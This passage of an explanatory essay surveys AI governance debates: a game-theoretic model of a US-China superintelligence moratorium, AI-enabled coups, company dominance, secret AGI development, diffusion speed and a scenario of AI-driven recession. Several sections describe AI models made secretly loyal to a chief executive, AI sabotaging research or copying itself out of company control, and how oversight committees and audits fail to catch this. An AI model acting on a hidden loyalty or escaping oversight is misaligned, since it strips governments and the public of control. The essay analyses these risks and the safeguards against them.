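Rendall and colleagues doubt that China has joined such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find little in China's public statements or behaviour to suggest that it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in the story. The United States hasn't consistently acted as if it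 were in a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

However, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan, and the government may have different aims. Public behaviour is also a poor guide to secret programmes, and China's lower spending on chips reveals little about its intentions because export controls limit what it can buy. The evidence suggests that there is no visible race on the scale of the nuclear one, but it can't rule out a hidden project.

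China might still start racing if it came to believe America was racing. Rendall and colleagues therefore want the two countries to work together on AI safety, and Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Countries can take some steps without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries. A country that learned how to align superintelligence would have the same reason to tell its rivals.

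### When a moratorium serves both sides

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually argue that each country would do better by racing, whatever the other did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show that whether this is true depends on how bad losing control of the AI would be. Two of the researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, and the paper has not been peer reviewed, though anyone can check its mathematics.

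Two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W = 1, the winner takes everything and the loser gets 0. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. A winner that raced has a safety level *s* of 0.85, which means a 15% chance of catastrophe, while a winner that paused has *s* = 1 and no such risk. If *r* is the rival's safety level, a state's expected payoff is:

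P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)C] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − W) − (1 − *r*)C]

A state that races while its rival pauses also multiplies its odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − *s*)/σ. Here *s* is a racer's safety level and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. With σ = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5, so a state that would otherwise have had an even chance wins 82% of the time.

If the rival pauses, pausing is the better reply when

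C ≥ [W/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × *q* − 1

Again *s* is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states follow the same policy. For two equal states with W = 1, *q* is 0.5 and the threshold is about 1.6. A joint pause is then stable if the payoff gap between defeat and losing control is at least 1.6 times the gap between victory and defeat. The table gives one state's payoffs below the threshold, above it, and when losing control is much worse still.

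| Policies | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both states therefore race and get 0.28 each, although each would get 0.50 if both paused. When C is 3, a state does best by pausing if its rival pauses and by racing if its rival races, so the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other to pause. When C is above about 8.9, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races.

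The threshold of 1.6 falls to about 0.8 if W is 0.7 instead of 1, because losing is then less bad. It also falls to about 0.8 if σ doubles, because the advantage from racing is then less certain. A fast takeoff would probably give the loser no time to recover, which would push W towards 1 and make a pause harder to sustain.

A large lead can also prevent a pause. Suppose one state would win 95% of the time if both followed the same policy, with C = 3 and W = 1. The leader would pause regardless of what its rival did, but the follower would race, because its payoff would be 0.08 from racing and only 0.05 from pausing. Plan A addresses this problem by promising China an enforced tie.

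In the model, if both states pause, one of them still wins, but without risk. The pause therefore represents slow, perfectly safe development rather than a full moratorium. A ban under which nobody built superintelligence would need its own payoff. A pause that left even a small chance of catastrophe would also be less attractive than it appears in the table.

Roussel and colleagues leave verification out of the model, though they acknowledge that without it a moratorium might fail even if both states wanted one. Under the model's payoffs, with C = 3, pausing is the better choice if a state thinks its rival is at least 48% likely to pause too. With C = 2, it needs to be at least 79% sure. The model also omits sabotage, which could help to enforce a pause. With C = 1, a state gains only 0.07 by racing while its rival pauses, so a threat of sabotage would remove the incentive to race if the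 expected loss were greater than 0.07 and the rival noticed the racing in time.

The model also assumes that both states know the value of C. Real leaders would act on their own beliefs, which could differ. If one government put C at 1 and the other at 3, the first would race and the second would have to race too, even though it would have preferred a joint pause. Leaders who think defeat is as bad as extinction would put C near zero. Hendrycks and colleagues fear this attitude, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

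Roussel and colleagues think the perceived danger of superintelligence is rising. They cite expert warnings, the safety institutes that several governments founded in 2023 and 2024, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But their polls mostly measure American public opinion, which Chinese leaders and the American president may not share. Rendall and colleagues, writing later in 2026, found that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

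## A company or a small group taking power

A government preoccupied with a rival state could also lose power at home, to the company that builds its AI or to a few people in its own ranks. Either would need far fewer helpers than past coup plotters did, because AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to take part.

### The people who can refuse

Nobody can collect taxes, run prisons or fight a war alone, so even a dictator depends on many people's cooperation. When nationalist troops occupied Berlin in March 1920 and proclaimed a new government, civil servants ignored its orders, workers went on strike, and the new government collapsed within days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but their special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and that coup failed too. Many other coups have succeeded, but a ruler who needs a million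 people has to keep them willing, which limits what he can order them to do.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that AI could remove this limit even in established democracies. The first risk factor it identifies is AI that is openly loyal to one person. A head of state might insist that military AI put his orders above the law, and strikes would lose their force once AI could do the strikers' jobs.

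AI could also have a hidden loyalty to one person, advancing that person's interests while appearing to serve everyone within the law. If AI designs its own successors, a single compromised model could pass the loyalty on to all of them. The leaders of AI companies have the best opportunity to build in such a loyalty.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, while everyone else had much weaker systems.

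Each danger calls for its own safeguards. Rules that make AI refuse to help with a coup guard against open loyalty, as does getting military AI from several suppliers. Preventing hidden loyalty requires independent audits and security that also restrains the company's own leaders. To prevent exclusive access, companies would share their best AI with several bodies that can check each other, such as the executive, the legislature and the courts. But full access would help a legislature little if the AI secretly worked for the head of the company that supplied it.

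### How a short lead could become dominance

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks a company could gain this kind of power largely because everyone else would need its product. Her first example in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) is defence against AI. Software developers already use AI to find and patch flaws that other AIs could exploit. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and police may need it to stop drones that can hunt people down. Eventually every military would depend on AI for protection against other countries' AI.

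As long as several companies sell AI of similar quality, a government can use one company's AI to check another's. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But an intelligence explosion would turn the same gap in time into a much larger gap in ability.

She expects this to become a serious danger around what she calls research parity. In a post about milestones on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she defines parity as the point at which removing all the AIs would slow AI research more than removing all the people. Companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She guesses that within another year research would go faster without people than with them. A company a few months ahead at parity could soon have an AI that neither human institutions nor any other AI could defend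 against. If that company were Anthropic, people might have to rely on its AI, Claude, for protection against Claude itself.

The company could sell this AI to the government, which would make the police and the military dependent on one supplier. If the AI obeyed the chief executive rather than the official chain of command, the government would in effect be full of double agents. The company could instead keep the AI for itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

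Keeping several companies level with each other would prevent this, but Cotra thinks it would be hard to engineer and would leave each company less time for safety. She prefers two other rules, both of which need an outside body to verify compliance:

- A company must sell to anyone any model that it uses internally.
- A company must train its AI to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive from secretly changing this.

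The first rule widens access but doesn't make it equal, because a company with more chips can run far more copies than its customers can afford. It also puts a dangerous model on the market sooner. The second rule addresses loyalty directly but offers less protection against a government that can change the law. One reader thought partial or full nationalisation was more likely than a company takeover, and that it would be dangerous too, because it would give the executive branch control over what AI is trained to value.

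### Factories, energy and soldiers

A company can research, plan, persuade and hack from its data centres. To build its own weapons, it would need factories, materials, test sites and workers. It would also depend on suppliers it doesn't control for electricity and chips, and it has no army to defend its facilities or supply lines.

How long these needs would hold a company back depends on how quickly AI advances physical technology. A Planned Obsolescence post on takeoff speeds contrasts two views of what happens once AI can do all of scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view, AI becomes superhuman within months while physical technology barely changes, and then invents within months, weeks or days what would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI can't improve that quickly until machines also build the chips, factories and power plants it depends on, so the transformation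 takes years and outsiders can see it coming.

Cotra argues that a six-month lead in AI would probably be decisive if it produced a lead of centuries in weapons technology. If physical technology advanced ten times faster than today, a six-month lead would amount to five years of weapons development at today's pace, which probably wouldn't be enough to defeat a nuclear-armed state. A two-century lead would require progress 400 times faster than today's.

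In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how soon AI could maintain and expand its own physical infrastructure without people. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He doubts that robots will soon match human hands or run for long without expensive repairs. He points out that chip factories rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone who works in those factories vanished, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart them.

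Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, and that AI could learn unwritten skills through practice. But factories make at most tens of thousands of these robots a year. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would take about 13 years to reach 100 million a year. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* warns that current growth may not last, because it starts from tiny numbers and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing.

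A coup would need far fewer machines than a whole economy, and a company could pay people to build them, though those people could refuse. Lee thinks that even if AI made all the important decisions, a society might need tens of millions of people for physical work, and he hopes they wouldn't put up with taking orders from AI. Refusal would only help if workers knew what they were working on, and a supplier making one component might not.

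In a faster takeoff, a company's AI becomes superhuman before the company has any physical force. On Lee's view, this gap could last for years, during which a government could send in the police. On Cotra's fast view, it might last only weeks. A company could also make up for its lack of force by taking control of the state's existing weapons.

### A chief executive's quiet takeover

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an AI Futures Project story by Kastner (2025), describes a chief executive coming to power this way. The story uses the companies and dates of *AI 2027*, but here OpenBrain's AI has the goals its trainers give it. Nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power.

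In July 2027 he fears that the government will panic about AI and either nationalise OpenBrain or regulate it out of existence. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that never refuses a request and keeps no record of conversations. In August he orders it to make the company's future models secretly loyal to him, and puts off deciding whether to use them. The institutions that might have stopped him then fail one after another.

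| When | Institution | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's internal controls | A few compliant employees give him the access he asks for, believing that he is hunting for spies |
| Late 2027 | The government's Oversight Committee | It takes away his special access, but the AI it now supervises is already loyal to him |
| Early 2028 | Rival companies | The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain their compute; their own AIs inspect Agent-5 and find nothing |
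| Late 2028 | The Pentagon | It asks Agent-5 to develop AI for autonomous weapons and misses the hidden flaws |
| Late 2028 | The media and the election | Agent-5 quietly promotes him online, and a politician close to him wins the presidency |
| After 2028 | The presidency and Congress | He replaces the president's advisers with his own people, and elected officials keep their titles but lose their power |

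Only the first failure happens before the AI is loyal to him. After that, the government's efforts to take control help him. The committee reassures officials that they are in charge, and the merger removes the companies with the strongest motive to expose him. The rival chief executives suspect that the AI is secretly loyal to him, but officials dismiss this as envy and won't give up their best AI during a race with China. This committee has only formal authority, unlike its counterpart in *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending.

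In Cotra's scenario, the company could dominate a government even if the government knew exactly what was happening, because nothing else would match the company's AI. In Kastner's, the chief executive needs the government not to know, but he doesn't need his own arms factory because the state and the rest of the economy build everything for him.

The AI Futures Project's staff put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over. They think the chance is higher if small groups are included. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had earlier warned his fellow founders in an email against a structure that would let one of them become a dictator. The email became public in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman.

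A reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that subtle manipulation could raise a chief executive's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, though he wasn't confident of this. If the chance without a secretly loyal AI were one in a thousand, a tenfold increase would raise it to only about 1%. The estimate is hard to test, but the story's last stages do depend on Agent-5 being extremely good at politics, while its early stages depend mostly on careless security.

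The plotters would also have to trust the AI a great deal. If nobody can check its goals, the chief executive couldn't tell a loyal AI from one that planned to betray him later, because both would behave the same way. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that attempting such a coup would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over, because the plotters would have to give it power without people to keep it under control. This risk might deter a cautious person, but it would do little to stop someone who already believed his company had solved alignment.

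Kastner thinks a sufficiently concerned government could prevent secret loyalties, and that this would be easier than preventing misalignment. He recommends early transparency, monitoring that even executives can't switch off, and published rules for AI behaviour that also apply to the models a company uses internally. He also recommends that no single person or AI understand the whole security system. These measures would have to be in place before AI could hide its goals and train its own successors. In the story, they would have helped in July 2027, but by September it would have been too late.

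### Whether to build AGI in secret

These safeguards depend on outsiders knowing what a company has built. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that companies typically announce a new ability three to nine months after it first exists. He predicts that the first company to build AGI will try to keep it secret for longer, for fear of a public backlash, faster competition and being shut down.

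A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide what to do about their warnings. That group would also settle political questions that nobody had elected it to settle, such as whose side the AI should take in a conflict between the company and the government. Even people with good intentions might misuse their position, for instance to avoid prosecution for risks they had taken earlier.

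Kokotajlo expects the company to tell the White House. If the president learned about the project from a whistleblower, he might shut it down, but if he was already involved, he would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. So the government's involvement could make the project harder for everyone else to challenge.

An AI could cause harm well before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that an AI used internally could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control. A developer working in secret would expose people to these risks without their knowledge or consent.

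Kokotajlo used to support secrecy. He thought openness would intensify the race, and that whoever neglected safety or used AI most aggressively would win. He now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can regardless, and that China will learn about an American project even if the American public doesn't, much as Stalin learned more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did.

Secrecy is easier to justify when it protects methods and model weights. *AGI in a vulnerable world* (Bergal, 2020) describes a future in which very many people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build a safe version. Bergal considers this more likely if progress depends mainly on software, individuals can get plenty of compute, and organisations are bad at keeping their software secret. The most capable models still need far more chips than an individual can buy, which provides some protection. Publishing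 a method that needs fewer chips would weaken that protection, and nobody could withdraw the method once it was public.

Secrecy may also fail against China, its main target. According to Rodriguez, security experts at major AI companies have told Kokotajlo that China could take whatever it really wanted. If so, secrecy mostly keeps information from people who might object, though it could still slow down terrorists and weaker states that lack China's spying ability.

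Kokotajlo proposes that AI companies keep little secret besides their model weights. They would publish their best internal test results and their safety case, meaning their reasons for believing that their AI is safe. They would let at least 10,000 outside researchers study the models they use internally, under close monitoring, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without prior approval. He admits that dangerous people would learn some things sooner, but thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback.

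The compromise works for test results and safety arguments, since a score shows what an AI can do without explaining how to build it. Giving 10,000 researchers access is riskier, because one of them could use the model for an attack or use its answers to copy its abilities. A government could start with disclosure and give fewer researchers access.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that good governance of AI companies will become increasingly crucial, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* argues that Anthropic should therefore push for more than federal transparency legislation. In Kastner's story, transparency rules would have exposed little unless they covered who could change the company's models and switch off its monitoring.

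### Competitors, leaks and the state's force

Competitors close behind the leader are probably the best protection in a slow takeoff. A company three months behind has almost the same AI, so a government can switch suppliers or use the rival's model to look for hidden loyalties. In a fast takeoff, a three-month gap could leave the rival's AI too weak to detect them, as happens in Kastner's story. Competitors would remain useful if ideas leaked quickly enough to keep their AIs similarly capable. But having more competitors also means there are more chief executives who might want power.

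Employee leaks are a weaker safeguard in a faster takeoff, because fewer people know about the plot and they have less time to reveal it. Suppose everyone who knows has a 1% chance of leaking each month, independently of the others. If 300 people have to keep the secret for two years, a leak is practically certain. With 30 people and three months, the chance falls to 60%, and with three people over the same period it is 9%. Kastner's chief executive faces even less risk of a leak, because the employees who help him don't know what they are helping with. Even if someone does leak, that won't stop the plot unless someone with power acts on it.

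The state's monopoly on force is a stronger check on a company. Data centres are large and their locations are known, and police can arrest a chief executive however capable his AI is. In Kastner's story, the AI is secretly changed more than a year before it spreads through the military. Soldiers would obey the president throughout that time, but he has no reason to send them.

A fast takeoff could help the state in one respect. Armies take years to replace people and equipment, so a company might build superintelligence while human soldiers still held nearly all the weapons. The government would have to recognise the danger within weeks, before the company's AI could disable government communications or persuade the country's leaders to wait. In a slower takeoff, the government would have more time to investigate, but machines might gradually replace its soldiers, and carrying out an order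 to move against the company could then depend on AI the company had built.

The same force offers no protection when the person seizing power already commands it. A president with loyal AI could use it to replace the people in the army who might refuse orders, without having to defeat the army. Legislators would have to limit that replacement while those people could still stop a takeover by refusing, for example by requiring that military AI reject unlawful orders and that no single official could change its instructions. A faster takeoff would leave legislators less time to pass such a law, but an army still made up mostly of people would be better able to enforce it.

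## How fast AI spreads through the economy, and the political crises that follow

A more capable AI changes little outside the company that built it until other people adopt it. An army, for example, still needs human soldiers until someone buys machines that could replace them, tests the machines and trusts them with weapons. Hospitals, banks and law firms face similar choices. The spread of a technology into everyday use is called diffusion, and forecasters disagree about its speed almost as much as they disagree about the speed of AI research. If diffusion takes decades, governments can deal with AI through ordinary laws, but if millions of office workers lose their jobs within two years, voters could force a crisis long before anyone builds superintelligence.

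### Why adoption could take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, and will transform the economy gradually. In their account, researchers first invent a method, developers then turn it into products, and people and firms adopt those products one at a time. Widespread use may also require new laws and differently organised firms. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster AI research directly speeds up only the first.

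For example, if invention takes 2 years, product development 3 and widespread adoption 15, the whole process takes 20 years. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls only to 18.2 years. If it also makes product development ten times faster, the total is still 15.5 years.

Safety is one reason for slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, because it is hard to foresee how a complex model will fail. Their example is a sepsis detection tool from the health software company Epic, which did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly relied on doctors having found the infection first.

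Organisations also take a long time to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI may be following a similar path. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

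AI also has to learn from real-world experience, which can slow its spread. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers needed data from real roads and couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on them. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. The comparison with cars is weaker for office work, where mistakes often do little harm and are easy to reverse.

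### Resilience instead of emergency powers

If AI does most of its harm when people use it, governments still have many chances to act after a company has trained a model. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as training licences or bans on models that anyone can download. They argue that the necessary knowledge is already widespread and that training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become increasingly harsh. Nonproliferation would also leave many users dependent on a few models and exposed to the same flaws. If someone then stole the weights, a society that had relied on keeping them secret would have few other defences.

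They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit harm and recover from it. Governments could hire more technical experts, protect whistleblowers, set up early warning systems and help software developers use AI to find security flaws. They could also strengthen the free press and the labour market, which would help however AI develops.

Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's other proposals, such as releasing open models and dividing authority among several regulators, would help prevent a few companies from dominating AI but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Central control has the opposite effects, so a compromise may protect against neither danger. They favor cautiously spreading access to AI for now and being ready to change course.

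Narayanan and Kapoor think regulators can stop companies from racing each other to cut corners on safety by holding them responsible for the harm they cause. For example, Cruise, a self-driving car company, expanded more aggressively than its competitor Waymo, had worse safety results and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor think countries have less reason to race in this way, because a country that adopts AI carelessly mostly hurts its own people. But their analysis excludes military AI, so it doesn't cover the fear of a rival's weapons, which might lead a state to sabotage or attack an AI project.

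In May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, asked whether AI really was normal. He accepted that it was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its cyber and biological dangers justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies could release. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call a measure extraordinary if it does one or more of the following, and want a stronger justification the more of them it does:

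- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet.
- It restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

By these criteria, they considered voluntary pre-release tests of models mild and export controls on chips modest. They were more worried by the government's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and by rumours that AI companies would need licences. They understood why people wanted the president to use the Defense Production Act, which he can do without waiting for Congress. A month later, an export order took two Anthropic models offline, also without a new law.

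Narayanan and Kapoor compare such measures to the American government's attempts to restrict encryption software. The government limited exports and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer, but courts and later executive decisions removed the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking. They acknowledge that the public sometimes accepts new state powers, as it did when the FBI expanded surveillance in response to dynamite bombings.

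Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that resilience requires agencies to cooperate and Congress to pass laws and provide money, none of which the federal government does well. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain poorly defended. They estimate that restricting the best models would provide a few months at most before others caught up. That is too little time for a hospital to replace its computer systems, but it could be enough to fix many software flaws if AI did the work. So even on their account, combining a temporary restriction with a resilience programme could be more useful than either alone.

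### The most eager users

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that this account puts too much weight on cautious institutions, and that the most eager users determine how fast AI spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, although hospitals still lacked a good sepsis tool. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These professionals could type in a question without waiting for their employers to redesign anything.

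These surveys count someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who uses AI all day. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise other adoption figures for this reason. The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use can also mislead, since an official who asked an AI just once how to set tariffs could affect the whole economy.

Its strongest argument is that a takeoff needs only a few adopters. AI companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, with little regulation to slow them down. Governments and armed forces are the next most important adopters, and they had already started using AI. In one survey, 51% of government employees said they used it daily or several times a week. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year before a similar deal in *AI 2027*. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories wouldn't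 stop a company from automating its research, and it could leave the public unaware of how far the company had got.

The AI Futures Project also doubts that learning from the world has to take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the long development of self-driving cars may only show how inefficiently today's AI learns. Future AI might need far less data, but learning faster wouldn't make a regulator approve a medical device sooner or persuade a hospital to buy it.

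Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their argument would hold even if AI improved itself, because an AI can't remove the outside limits on its use by improving its own design. They also pointed out that Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario predicted the technology very well but, as he acknowledged, mostly got its social effects wrong. *AI 2027* may therefore also predict the technology better than the politics.

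*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, objects that a gradual start doesn't prove AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. The critic might still accept the policies of those who see AI as normal technology, but for the opposite reason: because AI isn't normal, the West can't safely slow down its own defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

### What both sides accept, and what would separate them

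In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the writers of *AI 2027*. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until then, and that it won't be normal if companies build and deploy strong AGI within the next decade. They also agree on the following:

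- Before strong AGI, AI will spread fairly gradually, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably be able to switch to others.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, and AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons.
- Companies should report their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
- Governments need enough expertise to follow the industry, and should watch for an intelligence explosion that a company is keeping secret.

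High test scores won't settle the dispute, because both sides thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and both accepted that such scores can overstate what AI does in practice. They disagree more clearly about what happens outside the tests.

| Question | Narayanan and Kapoor | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI do simple tasks, such as booking a flight, as reliably as a person? | Probably much later than ten years from 2025 | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten |
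| How long will people outperform AI at many jobs? | At least 50 years | Probably less than ten |
| What happens once AI fully automates AI research? | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, hold progress back | Progress speeds up dramatically |

*Lab vs. Life* attributes the disagreement to different views of where progress happens. In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect each advance to depend on experience from real use. An AI that could learn a job at an unfamiliar company as quickly as a new employee, without training for that industry, would be evidence against their view. Their view would gain support if AI kept beating experts on tests but still needed years of adjustment in each industry.

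Automated research would be the most decisive evidence, but the public might not see it in time, which is one reason both sides want companies to disclose more. Partial automation would do little to settle the disagreement. One reader of the joint statement imagined an AI that did 60–70% of the research work while people still supplied the important ideas. Both sides would expect a modest acceleration in that case, because the work left to people would limit the overall pace.

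Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their test of AI agents, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, into a warning system for abilities that could transform particular industries. They concede that if their view is wrong, it is probably completely wrong.

### A recession that begins in offices

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, by James van Geelen and Alap Shah, describes AI spreading much faster. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published the piece, which reached Wall Street in February 2026 and is written as a memo from June 2028. The preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction" and raises the question of whether AI could be bad for investors because it works as well as its supporters hope.

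The crisis begins with businesses that handle tedious tasks for their customers. AI agents can compare flights, prepare tax returns, give financial advice and do routine legal work, so customers stop paying others for these services. Firms cut their staff, and well-paid professionals move into gig work, which pushes down wages for gig workers who never had office jobs.

Output still grows, but more of the income goes to the owners of AI companies and less to people who would spend it. Van Geelen and Shah call this output "Ghost GDP" because it appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the rest of the economy. Professionals struggle to repay mortgages they took out on their old salaries. Software companies lose revenue and default on their loans, which hurts the investment funds that lent to them. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American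 companies, falls 38% from its peak. The chapter titles in a reading by Askwho Casts AI show the same progression, from "sector risk" to "systemic risk" and a "daisy chain of correlated bets".

The financial crisis would soon cause a political one. The American government raises most of its money from income and payroll taxes, so its revenue would fall just as more people needed help. It could borrow, tax the AI companies or cut spending, and each choice would anger someone powerful. The people losing their jobs would include lawyers, accountants and managers, who vote, donate to campaigns and know how to organise.

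The essay drew millions of views, and shares in large technology and financial firms fell. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". The essay was probably not the only cause, since investors had already sold shares several times over the previous year for fear of cheaper Chinese AI or a bubble. Still, a widely read scenario may cause some of the alarm it describes before anyone loses a job.

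### Would demand collapse?

Within days, economists and financial commentators attacked the essay's logic. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, accused the essay's writers of ignoring the fundamentals of macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

"Ghost GDP" conflicts with basic accounting. Whatever a company sells is income for someone, and that person either spends it or saves it. If workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 40, moving $1 trillion a year from wages to profits reduces consumer spending by $500 billion. But owners may invest what they don't spend, for instance in data centres, which pays construction workers and chipmakers. Total demand falls only if investment, exports and government spending don't make up the difference. Cheaper services would also leave customers with more money for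 other things.

The timing is another problem. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Thompson found that American unemployment was still below 5% in May 2026, and that employment and wages were rising even in jobs that seemed vulnerable. National averages can hide damage to smaller groups, such as recent graduates. But for unemployment to reach 10.2% by mid-2028, about nine million more people would have to be out of work within roughly two years, about as large an increase as in the 2008 financial crisis. Firms would have to replace workers much faster than they reorganised around electricity.

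Both sides of the earlier debate would find this surprising. In the joint statement, even *AI 2027* expects gradual diffusion before strong AGI. But a worker who can switch tasks may still have to accept much lower pay, as many professionals do in Citrini's story. Debt makes such losses more dangerous, because mortgage payments stay the same when a salary halves. A small fall in total spending could therefore cause serious financial trouble if it hit people and companies with large loans.

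A political crisis can happen without a collapse in demand, so economists can reject the recession Citrini describes and still expect public anger. In early industrial Britain, output per worker rose for decades while wages barely grew. The economy expanded, partly because factory owners reinvested their profits, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that harsh conditions and inequality helped give rise to socialism and Marxism. They also expect AI to cause inequality and large job losses in some occupations.

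### Whether support for building AGI could crumble

That anger could turn against AGI. In *The AI Takeoff Political Economy*, Anton Leicht compares AI to nuclear power, which looked like the future of energy in the 1950s. Growth in American nuclear power stalled after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the Soviet Union became warier after Chernobyl. He thinks support for AGI could disappear just as quickly after an accident, an election or a wave of job losses.

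In 2024 and 2025 an American dockworkers' union blocked the automation of ports, although rival countries had already automated theirs. Leicht expects AI to threaten workers who are richer, more numerous and more visible than dockworkers, and who could still vote even if strikes no longer helped them. He also warns that technology leaders had tied themselves closely to the Republicans, which gave Democrats a reason to oppose AI when they returned to power.

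By early December 2026, political support for developing AGI had become less stable, with threats from Republicans as well as Democrats. The Republican administration had acted against Anthropic and considered taking shares in AI companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted much larger public stakes. None of this means abandoning AGI, since a government that owns shares in AI companies benefits when they succeed.

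Polls help explain why opposition had not yet led to a ban. Most Americans in the survey cited by Roussel and colleagues opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe, but voters in other polls ranked AI as the least important issue. Someone can want AI companies to slow down and still vote on prices or immigration. Even so, a minority who vote on AI can change the result of a close race. If 4% of voters choose a candidate mainly because of AI, and three quarters of them favour restrictions, the candidate who promises restrictions gains two percentage points on their opponent.

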